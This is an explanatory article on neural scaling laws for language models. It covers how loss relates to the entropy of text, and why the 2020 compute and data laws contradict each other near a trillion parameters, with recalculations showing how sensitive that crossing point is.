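# The predicted breakdown point of language model scaling laws and the entropy of English text

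## Background: loss, entropy and power laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it, such as the number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), released by OpenAI in January of that year, presented an influential set of these formulas for language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. The researchers fitted simple curves to the performance of models of many sizes, and the curves suggested that larger models would keep improving at a predictable rate. Two of the curves contradict each other when extended to about a trillion parameters, and the researchers guessed that this point might mark where a model has learned everything it can from text. Judging that guess requires knowing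 what the curves measure and how unpredictable English is.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue", "green" or "clear" is likely to come next and "refrigerator" is not. In practice the model works with tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The OpenAI models of 2020 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at each step they produced 50,257 probabilities that added up to one.

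To score a single prediction, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute

loss = −ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The unit is the nat, a measure of information. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.11 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss is zero only if the model gave the right token a probability of exactly one. A model that knew nothing, and spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, would score 10.8 nats every time.

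The average of this quantity over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, which the scaling laws describe. If a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, the losses are 1.61, 0.11, 0.69 and 3.00 nats, and their average is 1.35. The last token accounts for more than half of the total. Typically, a few surprising tokens contribute much of the loss.

The loss uses logarithms because probabilities multiply along a text. The model gives the whole passage a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.0045, and for a long passage the product becomes too small for a computer to represent. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Of two models, the one with the lower average loss on a passage therefore also gave the whole passage the higher probability.

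Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training. A model trained on the test sentences assigns them probabilities that are too high, so its loss partly reflects memorization. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens, about 3% of their collection, for testing.

### Entropy and the lowest possible loss

Some of the loss comes from the model's ignorance, and some of it from the text. Nobody, however well informed, can be sure which word a writer will choose next. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave this remaining uncertainty a measure, the entropy. If the possible next tokens have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

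H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...)

This is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities and uses them.

Suppose the true probabilities after the Walden Pond line are one half for "blue" and one quarter each for "green" and "clear". The entropy is then 1.04 nats. A model that swaps the probabilities of "blue" and "clear" has an average loss of 1.21 nats over many repetitions of the line. The extra 0.17 nats comes from the model's error and is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution, or simply the divergence.

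The split holds in general. Write p for a true probability, q for the model's probability, and Σ for a sum over all possible next tokens. Then

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

because the two terms in ln p on the right cancel. The left side is the expected loss, the first term on the right is the entropy, and the second is the divergence.

The divergence can't be negative. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is at most zero because the p values add up to one and the q values to no more than one. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

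No model can have an expected loss below the entropy of the text, and the best possible predictor's expected loss equals that entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal account of how adding parameters and data reduces the divergence between the model's predictions and the true distribution but leaves the entropy unchanged. The limit applies to averages, so a model may well score below the entropy on one easy sentence, and it will do so on any passage it has memorised.

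For real text, the lowest achievable loss depends on how much the predictor has already read. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write Hₙ for the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. Hₙ falls as n grows, since a longer context rules out more continuations, and it approaches the entropy rate as the context becomes unlimited. OpenAI's 2020 figures are averages over windows of 1,024 tokens, including the first few, which have almost no context, so even a perfect predictor would average somewhat more than the entropy rate.

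The true probabilities are also unknown. Counting how often each token follows each context works only for contexts of a word or two, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length and most of them never occur twice. Researchers can instead train a good model and use its loss as an upper bound on the entropy. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated Hₙ this way, using models trained on more and more data until the values for short contexts settled.

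### Nats, bits, characters and words

Machine-learning papers usually report loss in nats per token, while much of the work on the entropy of English uses bits per character. One nat is 1.44 bits. The number of characters per token and tokens per word depends on the text and the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues gave 4.3 characters per token and 1.4 tokens per word for their data. A loss of 2 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token, which at those ratios is 0.67 bits per character or 4.04 bits per word.

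| Nats per token | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token | Bits per character | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 5% | 4.33 | 1.01 | 6.06 |
| 2.0 | 14% | 2.89 | 0.67 | 4.04 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 1.44 | 0.34 | 2.02 |

The second column is the geometric mean, the probability that would produce the same loss if every token had it. A "word" here is a string between two spaces, including any attached punctuation.

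These ratios apply to one tokenizer and one collection of web pages. A vocabulary with longer entries needs fewer tokens for the same text, and each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. Kaplan and colleagues expected that changing the vocabulary would multiply the loss by a constant factor. It is safer to compare models with different tokenizers in bits per character on the same text.

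### The 2020 experiments

Jared Kaplan, of Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, and Sam McCandlish, of OpenAI, led the work with eight colleagues. They trained transformers, the type of network used in nearly all large language models, and varied their size, the amount of data and the length of training.

The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because the trends were much cleaner without them. The text was WebText2, a collection of web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, a rough sign that people found the page worth reading. It held 20.3 million documents, 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens. To measure the effect of dataset size, the team trained one fixed network on subsets of the text, the smallest with about 22 million tokens, and ended each run when the loss on the test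 text stopped falling.

The team reported that the trends held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. The fit was poor at the smallest amounts of data, where one pass through the text took only 40 parameter updates. The paper lists this as a caveat, along with the lack of any solid theory behind the formulas. The shape of the network mattered very little within those ranges, and deep, narrow models did about as well as shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters.

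### Power laws

In each case the loss followed a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The general form is

L = (X₀ / X)^α

where L is the loss, X is the resource, X₀ is a constant and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln L = α ln X₀ − α ln X. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α, which makes a power law easy to spot and tempting to extend with a ruler. The team also tried other shapes, such as a logarithm, and they fitted visibly worse.

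Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in PF-days. One PF-day is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the compute of a run as six operations per parameter per token processed. Their standard schedule processed 131 billion tokens, about six passes through WebText2, so by this formula a model with 1.5 billion parameters would need about 14 PF-days.

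The compute law is the fit of loss against compute when model size and training method are chosen to make the best use of that compute. Its exponent was 0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. With the paper's constant, 3.1 × 10⁸ PF-days, the law gives 2.66 nats per token at 1 PF-day, 2.37 at 10 and 2.11 at 100. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

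Small changes in the exponent greatly change the compute predicted by such a long extrapolation. A fit to the raw data, before a correction for the number of tokens the model processed between updates, gave an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.050. With 0.057, halving the loss takes only about 190,000 times the compute. The team expected the corrected fit to extrapolate more reliably.

The fits were valuable because they made the gain predictable, even if 11% for ten times the money may look like a poor bargain. A laboratory could train a series of cheap models, draw the line through their losses and estimate the loss of a run that it had not yet paid for. It could also decide how to divide a budget between a larger network and more text. The 2020 fits favoured spending most of any increase on the network. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, scaling laws now guide decisions about large training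 runs across the industry.

### Why a pure power law has to fail

Extended far enough, a power law of this form predicts a loss arbitrarily close to zero, and a loss of zero would mean that every next token in every text was certain. The entropy of text is above zero, so the power law must break down at some point. Kaplan and colleagues wrote as much, but reported no sign of a breakdown at the top of their range. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) had already included a typical learning curve ending in an "irreducible error region", which its experiments had reached on toy problems but not in real applications.

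The usual remedy is to add a constant:

L = L∞ + (X₀ / X)^α

The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never passes, and the rest is the reducible loss. Only the reducible loss forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues used this form in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, an OpenAI follow-up on images, video and mathematics. They proposed that the constant estimates the entropy of the data and the reducible loss estimates the divergence. This requires that an unlimited transformer with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly, which they stated as an assumption. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the constant was 3.12 nats per token when fitted against model size and 3.13 when fitted against compute. That agreement is some evidence that the constant reflects the data and is not just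 an artefact of one fit.

There is now some theoretical support for the added constant as well. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model trained on more text can detect links between tokens further apart, and so use a longer context. If the entropy of the next token falls towards the entropy rate as a power of the context length, and the links between tokens also weaken as a power of distance, then the loss minus the entropy rate should be a power law in the amount of data. The exponent they predicted from statistics of the text alone agreed well with results from small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. These tests covered the case where data is the only limit, at scales far below those of commercial models.

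The 2020 fits for language models had no constant term, and the measurements could hardly have determined one. For illustration, a curve with a floor of 1 nat per token can match the 2020 compute law at one millionth of a PF-day and at 1 PF-day, and never differ from it by much more than 2% in between. At a million PF-days, however, the pure power law gives 1.33 nats and the curve with the floor gives 1.64. Henighan and colleagues had this problem with real data. Even after adding results from GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, they could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

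An independent estimate of the entropy would give only a rough limit on how far the pure law can hold. The loss predicted by the law falls to H nats when the compute equals 3.1 × 10⁸ PF-days divided by H²⁰. If the entropy is 1 nat, the law must fail by 310 million PF-days, and if it is 1.1 nats, by 46 million. A 10% error in the entropy therefore changes this limit by a factor of almost seven.

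## How the 2020 paper reached a contradiction near a trillion parameters

The entropy of text puts only a loose limit on the compute law. Kaplan and colleagues found a tighter one in their own results, without estimating entropy, in a section headed "Contradictions and a Conjecture". They calculated how much text a compute-efficient training run would use and the lowest loss that much text could support. For very large runs, the compute law predicts a loss below that minimum, which is impossible.

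### The compute law and the data law

In full, the compute law is

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

with C in PF-days. The data law is

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

where D is the number of distinct tokens in the training set. It describes training in which text is the only scarce resource. The network is large and can read the same text many times. Ten times more text multiplies the loss by 0.80. For the 23 billion tokens of WebText2 the law gives 2.09 nats per token, and for ten times as many it gives 1.68.

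The blogger nostalgebraist explained in *the scaling inconsistency* how a law that depends on compute can conflict with one that depends on data. A compute budget and a model size together fix how many tokens the model can process. The model can't learn from more distinct tokens than that, and it learns from fewer if it reads some of them twice. The data law gives the best loss obtainable from a given number of distinct tokens, even with unlimited compute. No run should therefore reach a lower loss than the data law gives for the number of tokens it processed.

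"Best obtainable" here means best with the networks and training methods of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues noted that they had not experimented with data augmentation or with regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training text. Improvements in either could have changed the fits.

### Why the text grows so slowly

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a larger compute budget allows a larger network, more tokens, or both. The team compared networks of many sizes and recorded which size gave the lowest loss for each budget. The best size followed a power law, about 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73 parameters, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best network is 5.4 times larger, which leaves enough compute for only 1.9 times as many tokens. In these fits, a compute-efficient run stops while its loss is still about 10% above the level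 the network would eventually reach. Further training would lower the loss, but using the same compute to train a larger network would lower it more.

The number of tokens follows by division:

tokens = 2C / 6N

where N is the number of parameters and C is now in operations. The factor of 2 comes from the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between two updates of its parameters. Small batches reach a given loss with the least compute but need many updates, one after another. Large batches need fewer updates and waste compute. The team assumed a compromise, the critical batch size, at which a run uses twice the minimum compute and twice the minimum number of updates. The C in the compute law is the minimum, so the real run costs 2C.

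If a training run never repeats text, its dataset is all the tokens it processes, which grow with compute C as C^(1 − 0.73), or C^0.27. The main text of the paper gives the dataset as 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 tokens, and the appendix gives 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27. Repeating text reduces the amount needed, so this is the fastest growth in text that a compute-efficient run could use.

According to the same paper, a network with N parameters needs a dataset of at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep its loss within about 0.02 nats of what unlimited text would give. For a billion parameters that is 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2. Since the compute-efficient N grows with training compute C as C^0.73, the required text grows as C^0.54. Ten times the compute therefore requires 3.5 times the text, but the compute-efficient run reads less than twice as much in a single pass. At a trillion parameters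 the requirement is nearly 4 trillion tokens, about ten times what the compute-efficient run would read.

Kaplan and colleagues described this as an overfitting problem that would arise even if training never reused any data. The term is a little misleading, because overfitting usually means that a model has fitted the peculiarities of its training text and does worse on new text. In a single pass, every token is new when the model reaches it, so the model can't benefit from having memorized it. The problem is that the text contains too little information for the model to reach the loss that the compute law predicts.

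### Where the two laws meet

Substituting the single-pass dataset size into the data law gives loss as a function of compute, with an exponent of 0.095 × 0.26, or 0.025, which the paper rounds to 0.03. The lowest loss possible with that much text therefore falls as about C^−0.03, more slowly than the C^−0.050 of the compute law. The table below shows the effect, calculated from the paper's constants and its appendix formula for the text.

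| Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens in one pass | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss from the data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 8.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.33 | 1.49 |

At 1 PF-day, the compute law predicts a loss 25% above the minimum set by the run's training text, so the laws are compatible. At 10,000 PF-days, the predicted loss is almost equal to that minimum. At a million PF-days, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, but the minimum is 1.49, so the laws contradict each other.

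The contradiction would disappear if the dataset grew faster. For the two losses to fall at the same rate, the dataset would have to grow as C^(0.050/0.095), or C^0.53. This is almost the same as the C^0.54 needed to avoid overfitting, as expected, because both figures describe how fast the dataset must grow to keep up with the model.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They called these values highly uncertain and said they could vary by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. Their largest network had 1.5 billion parameters, several hundred times fewer than at the crossing. They thought the most obvious interpretation was that the scaling laws break down at or before this point. They also guessed that the loss there might be an estimate of the entropy of text.

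### Recomputing the crossing

The published values are round numbers, and the paper contains more than one version of the constants behind them. The table below gives the crossing for several combinations of these constants. Every row except the published one is a calculation, not a result reported in the paper.

| Constants used | Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
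|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 10⁴ | 10¹² | 10¹² | 1.7 |
| Appendix formula for the text, 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.67 |
| Main-text formula for the text, 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 6 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1.49 |
| Main-text formula with the paper's other data fit | 3 × 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹² | 1.26 |

The appendix formula matches the published compute, model size and loss, but its token count is a quarter of the published one. The main-text formula comes close to the published token count, but its crossing is at ten times the published compute. No row reproduces all four published values. The appendix formula also agrees better with the rest of the paper. Dividing 2C by 6N with the fitted model size gives 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27. Multiplying the fitted batch size by twice the fitted minimum number of updates, as training at the critical batch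 size requires, gives almost the same result. The main-text coefficient of 4 × 10¹⁰ is about twice as large as the paper's other constants imply.

The last row uses a different fit of loss against data. The data law rests on runs of a single network, but the team also fitted one formula to runs that varied model size and dataset size together. For a network of unlimited size, this joint fit reduces to (1.8 × 10¹³ / D)^0.103. The paper describes the joint fit's parameters as only very slightly different from those of the separate fits. The two versions agree to within 1% at 22 million tokens and differ by 5% at the full 23 billion. With the main-text formula for the text, switching to the joint fit multiplies the compute at the crossing by about 30.

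There is a case for preferring the joint fit. The single network behind the data law had 36 layers and about 0.7 billion parameters. By the paper's own law for model size, (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, a network of that size could not get below 2.44 nats with any amount of text. The data law reaches 2.44 nats at about 4.5 billion tokens, so that network can't have followed the law much further, yet the crossing is calculated by applying the law at 250 billion tokens or more. The argument depends on the limit for a network of unlimited size, which the joint fit was designed to supply. But the form of the joint fit rests partly on an assumption that Kaplan and colleagues called speculative, that the effect of limited text shrinks in proportion to 1/D once text is plentiful. The rule that text must grow as N^0.74 also comes from the joint fit, since 0.74 is 0.076 divided by 0.103. With the data law's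 own exponent of 0.095 it would be N^0.80. The published derivation therefore uses the joint fit to show that the text grows too slowly, and the data law to locate the crossing.

Results from GPT-3 move the crossing slightly in the other direction. Henighan and colleagues list a compute law for language based on the GPT-3 runs, (3.47 × 10⁸ / C)^0.048. With the appendix formula for the text, it crosses the data law near 5,700 PF-days and 1.70 nats. This comparison mixes two sets of experiments, because the GPT-3 models used twice as much context and a slightly different collection of text. Henighan and colleagues estimated that these differences change the loss by less than about 2%, but a 2% error would be enough to move this crossing by a factor of 2.4.

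### Why small errors move the crossing so far

On a graph with logarithmic axes, both laws are straight lines. With the appendix formula for the amount of text, the compute line has a slope of −0.050 and the data line a slope of −0.026. If both axes have the same scale, the lines meet at an angle of about 1.4 degrees. Because they are almost parallel, a small shift in either line moves their meeting point a long way.

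The size of the effect follows from the formula for the crossing. At 1 PF-day the losses are 2.66 and 2.12, and the ratio between them shrinks as compute grows. The lines meet when

ln C = ln(2.66 / 2.12) / (0.050 − 0.0257) = 0.227 / 0.0243 = 9.3

which gives about 11,000 PF-days. The small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator about 41 times, and the result is then an exponent. Raising or lowering either line by 1% changes the compute at the crossing by a factor of 1.5. For comparison, the team estimated that runs differing only in their random starting point varied by about 0.02 nats, which is close to 1% of the losses in this range. A fit to many runs averages out much of this noise, but not errors that all the runs share.

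The crossing point is even more sensitive to the slopes. If the loss at 1 PF-day stays at 2.66 and the compute exponent is 10% lower, at 0.045, the lines meet near 125,000 PF-days. If it is 10% higher, at 0.055, they meet near 2,300. Kaplan and colleagues also derived the exponent indirectly from their fits to learning curves and got 0.054, which they reasonably called excellent agreement with the measured 0.050. But with 0.054, the crossing falls to about 3,000 PF-days. Using the rounded slope of −0.03 printed for the data line instead of −0.0257 moves the crossing from 11,000 to 85,000 PF-days.

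The loss at the crossing varies less than the compute, since a tenfold change in compute changes the loss by only 11%. The values above range from 1.26 to 1.70 nats per token, or 0.42 to 0.57 bits per character at the 2020 ratio of 4.3 characters per token. That is still a wide range for a number that might estimate the entropy of text.

The range of compute is much wider, from about 5,700 to 3 million PF-days, a factor of nearly 600. Every combination uses constants that OpenAI published in 2020. The stated uncertainty of an order of magnitude either way covers errors in one exponent at a time fairly well, but it is too narrow for the joint data fit, which puts the crossing at 300 times the published compute.

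The prediction is also uncertain because the crossing lies outside the kinds of runs the team had tried. The compute-efficient network trains on about 15 tokens per parameter at 1 PF-day, but only about 0.2 at the crossing. Henighan and colleagues cautioned that they had yet to train compute-optimal models with far fewer tokens than parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) examined fits in which every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter. Because model size and data then change together, many sets of constants match the runs almost equally well but give different predictions at other ratios. The problem worsens as the exponents for size and data get closer. In tests on models of 5 to 77 million parameters, studies that varied the ratio more freely gave better predictions of the loss of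 unseen models in 97.3% of comparisons. The 2020 experiments avoided the worst of this problem by varying model size and data separately. Still, their data law and joint fit show a milder form of it, since they nearly agree on the measured data but diverge beyond it.

### The same crossing on images

In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues repeated the analysis on images, mainly photographs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values and each value is a token, so an image has 768 tokens. The best model size for a compute budget C was about 2.8 × 10⁸ × C^0.74 parameters, which is almost the same growth rate as for text. Assuming one pass through the data, they calculated that the compute for an optimal run grows as the 3.9th power of the number of tokens, so training on ten times as many images uses about 8,000 times the compute. The corresponding number of tokens for a budget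 C is about 5 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, close to the formula in the main text of the earlier paper.

The researchers first plotted each network's loss during training against the number of tokens it had read. On the same graph they drew the data law for fully trained networks. Every learning curve lay above the data law, and the curves of larger networks lay closer to it. They then plotted the compute law and the data law against compute. The extended compute law eventually dropped below the data law, as it had for text.

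For images, the team could estimate the irreducible loss, so they plotted the reducible loss alone, and the lines still crossed. This rules out the explanation that the contradiction arises because the 2020 laws for text have no constant term for the entropy. The data trend gave an irreducible loss of 2,013 nats per image and the compute trend gave 2,023. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the values were 599 and 602. The team subtracted each trend's own estimate, so the exact position of the crossing depends slightly on this disagreement of about half a percent.

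To show how uncertain the position of the crossing was, the paper's figure shades the region that the data line would cover if the exponent for model size, 0.74, were 5% higher or lower. The band is wide, and the caption describes the projections as extremely sensitive to these trends. The exponents for model size and data sum to 1, so moving 0.74 by 0.037 changes the data exponent of 0.26 by 14%. For text, by the same arithmetic, a 5% change in the model-size exponent moves the crossing from 11,000 PF-days to 3,500 or 53,000.

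Henighan and colleagues also remarked that the lines had to cross somewhere, since two straight lines always intersect unless they are parallel. The existence of a crossing is therefore not evidence of anything special about text or images. The crossing lies ahead of the measured range because the compute line starts higher and falls faster. The team concluded that at least one of three trends had to fail at or before the crossing: the loss against compute, the loss against data, or the best model size against compute. Researchers revised the model-size trend in 2022, when a larger set of experiments put its exponent at 0.50 instead of 0.73, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* recounts.

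## The view that the crossing marks where text is exhausted

The most obvious reading of the crossing is that the fits break down at or before it, which requires no theory of language. Kaplan and colleagues go further and conjecture that the crossing estimates the point at which transformers reach their best possible performance on text.

### The conjecture

Up to the crossing, compute-efficient training needs only slow growth in text, but beyond it a larger network helps only if the supply of text grows much faster. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that this may be because a model at the crossing has already extracted all the reliable information in natural language. The remaining loss would then come from chance, such as which of several suitable words a writer happened to pick. More compute can't remove chance, so the loss would level off at or before 1.7 nats per token, and 1.7 would be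 a rough estimate of the entropy of text.

A value of 1.7 nats per token equals 2.45 bits per token. At the 2020 ratios, that is 0.57 bits per character or 3.4 bits per word. If that is the entropy, even a perfect predictor would typically give the right token a probability of only about 18%.

The crossing, at 2.38 nats per word, was plausible at the time. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) had set targets of 2.48 nats per word and 0.70 bits per character, near published lower bounds on the entropy of English that did not come from scaling laws. It calculated that reaching these targets would take 100 times the existing dataset for models that predict words and 971 times for models that predict characters. The crossing is only 4% below the first target but 19% below the second. The percentages differ because the targets imply about five characters per word,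 while WebText2 has six.

Another part of the 2020 paper fits the conjecture less well. Theory suggests that the critical batch size should grow without limit as the loss nears its minimum, but Kaplan and colleagues used a formula in which this happens only at a loss of zero. They justified it by noting that their models showed no sign of approaching the minimum, which was apparently much smaller than any loss they had reached. By their law for model size, their largest network could reach about 2.3 nats. A minimum of 1.7 nats would be only a quarter below that, which is hard to call much smaller.

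### Adding noise to the text

Kaplan and colleagues proposed a thought experiment to guess how the curve would look as it levelled off. Suppose every passage the model reads is followed by a string of random tokens. No model can predict these tokens, so each one adds ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, to the total loss. If 100 random tokens follow each window of 1,024 real tokens, and the total loss is still divided by 1,024, every model's average loss rises by 1.06 nats.

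Both the compute law and the data law shift up by this amount, so they still meet at the same compute, but the loss there rises from 1.7 to about 2.8. The curve of total loss now flattens earlier. At 10,000 PF-days, ten times more compute lowers the total by about 7% instead of 11%, although the model learns the real text exactly as fast as before.

The distance from the noise floor is a better measure of a model than the loss, and a small reduction in that distance could reflect a large improvement in quality. Kaplan and colleagues added that the crossing might be meaningful even if it came after the loss had levelled off. This weakens the link between the crossing and the floor, because if the loss can level off long before the crossing, the crossing doesn't show where the levelling begins or what loss the curve is approaching.

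### Floors in earlier learning curves

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a paper by a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had already described such a floor as the irreducible error region. The team attributed it partly to the randomness of the data and partly to other causes, such as wrongly labelled examples.

Their experiments also showed that one can easily mistake another limit for this floor. When they trained translation networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on more and more text, the errors followed a power law plus a constant to within 0.6%. The constant was the error at which the network ran out of capacity. When they chose the best network for each amount of text, the power law continued for longer. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6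 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer.

Even a bend in the best available curve may have a cause other than irreducible error. The Baidu team's language models began to drift above the power law on their larger datasets. The team responded by adjusting the training settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. They warned that it may be hard to tell irreducible error from a limitation of the model, and suggested checking human performance on the same task, since a model that people outperform has not reached the floor.

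### Reading the entropy from a constant

The constant that Henighan and colleagues added to the power law estimates entropy more directly than the point where two laws meet. This estimate comes from the shape of the whole trend and can't be made from a single model's loss.

The method works well on small images because their loss curves visibly bend. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fitted loss is about 660 nats per image at a millionth of a PF-day of compute, 618 at a thousandth and 606 at 1 PF-day. The first thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 6.4% and the second by only 1.8%. At 1 PF-day, 4 nats of reducible loss remain above the fitted constant of 602.

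The constants from the data trend and the compute trend agree closely, but this does not show that they equal the entropy, because both trends come from transformers. If even an unlimited transformer missed some pattern in the images, both constants would be too high by the same amount.

The constants from Henighan and colleagues' fits against model size and against compute, in nats per token, agree less well for other kinds of data:

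| Data | Constant from model size | Constant from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Larger images compressed into 256 codes | 3.99 | 4.09 |
| Larger images compressed into 1,024 codes | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Short videos | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems harder than the training set | 0.28 | 0.14 |
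| Text | none | none |

The mathematics row is a useful test because each question determines its answer, so the true entropy is zero. Yet neither constant is zero, and one is twice the other. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the problems were harder than those in training and this mismatch adds to the loss. Henighan and colleagues also thought that weight decay, a training technique, might have distorted the compute trend. Still, a constant that fits the measurements well may include more than entropy. They also urged caution about the fits against model size, because their largest models had not finished training.

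### Why the method failed for text

The slope of the curve explains why the same method gave no meaningful estimate for text. For a power law plus a constant, the slope on logarithmic axes is

slope = −α (1 − L∞ / L)

where L is the total loss, L∞ the constant and α the exponent of the reducible loss. When L is many times L∞, the slope is almost exactly −α and the curve looks like a pure power law. As L approaches L∞, the slope shrinks towards zero. A researcher can estimate L∞ only from this change in slope, and a straight line on logarithmic axes has none.

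The table below extends the earlier example, a curve with a floor of 1 nat, to other floors. Every curve matches the 2020 compute law at a millionth of a PF-day and at 1 PF-day. The third column shows how far each curve falls below the compute law at a thousandth of a PF-day, halfway between those points on a log scale.

| Assumed floor (nats per token) | Exponent of the reducible loss | Gap at the middle | Loss at 10,000 PF-days |
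|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0% | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.9% | 1.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.069 | 2.2% | 1.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.086 | 4.2% | 2.02 |
| 1.7 | 0.096 | 5.2% | 2.10 |

A floor of 0.5 nats would be almost invisible, since the random variation between runs was roughly half a percent of the loss at the middle of the range. A floor of 1.7 nats would bend the curve enough that careful measurements might detect it, but a straight line fitted to all the points, instead of just the two ends, would miss by only about half the gap shown. Correcting for batch size also changed the overall exponent from 0.057 to 0.050, so analysis choices can alter the slope as much as a modest floor would.

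The exponent and the floor are also tied together. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022), named here for its work on recovering clean images from noisy measurements, 

gives a simplified problem in which the best possible error is known. The exponents in that analysis came out smaller when the researchers left the floor in the error than when they subtracted it. In the same way, the higher the true floor for text, the more the measured 0.050 understates how fast the reducible loss falls.

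Researchers still have to assume a floor. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared 77 public models and 98 small ones of their own on recent web text. They fixed the floor at 0.317 nats per byte before fitting, then repeated the fits for floors from 0.260 to 0.334. That range is 0.38 to 0.48 bits per byte, and a byte of English is nearly always one character. The whole range is below the 0.57 bits per character at the crossing, though that figure is for different text.

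### Whether the crossing could measure entropy

The table of floors also shows a problem within the conjecture. If the entropy is 1.7 nats and the loss approaches it as the image losses approached theirs, a model at 10,000 PF-days would have a loss of about 2.1 nats, well above the floor. For the loss at the crossing to equal the entropy, the loss would have to follow the pure power law down to 1.7 nats and then stop abruptly. The image losses did not do this. Their compute and data lines crossed even after Henighan and colleagues subtracted the irreducible loss, so the crossing lay at a loss above the estimated entropy.

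Unlike the entropy of text, the crossing also depends on how a laboratory divides its compute between model size and training text. If the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.60 instead of C^0.73, and both loss laws stayed the same, the amount of text would grow as C^0.40 and the lines would meet at about 1.0 nats instead of 1.7.

Even a well-measured constant for text would equal the entropy only if an unlimited transformer could model text exactly. Some recent fits suggest that the constant depends on the model. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolated the losses of four families of open models to unlimited context on C4, a collection of web pages, and found limits from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character. The text has only one entropy, so at least three of the four limits must depend partly on the model. The limits varied even more with the choice of text. One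 family, OLMo, had a limit of 0.69 on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry.

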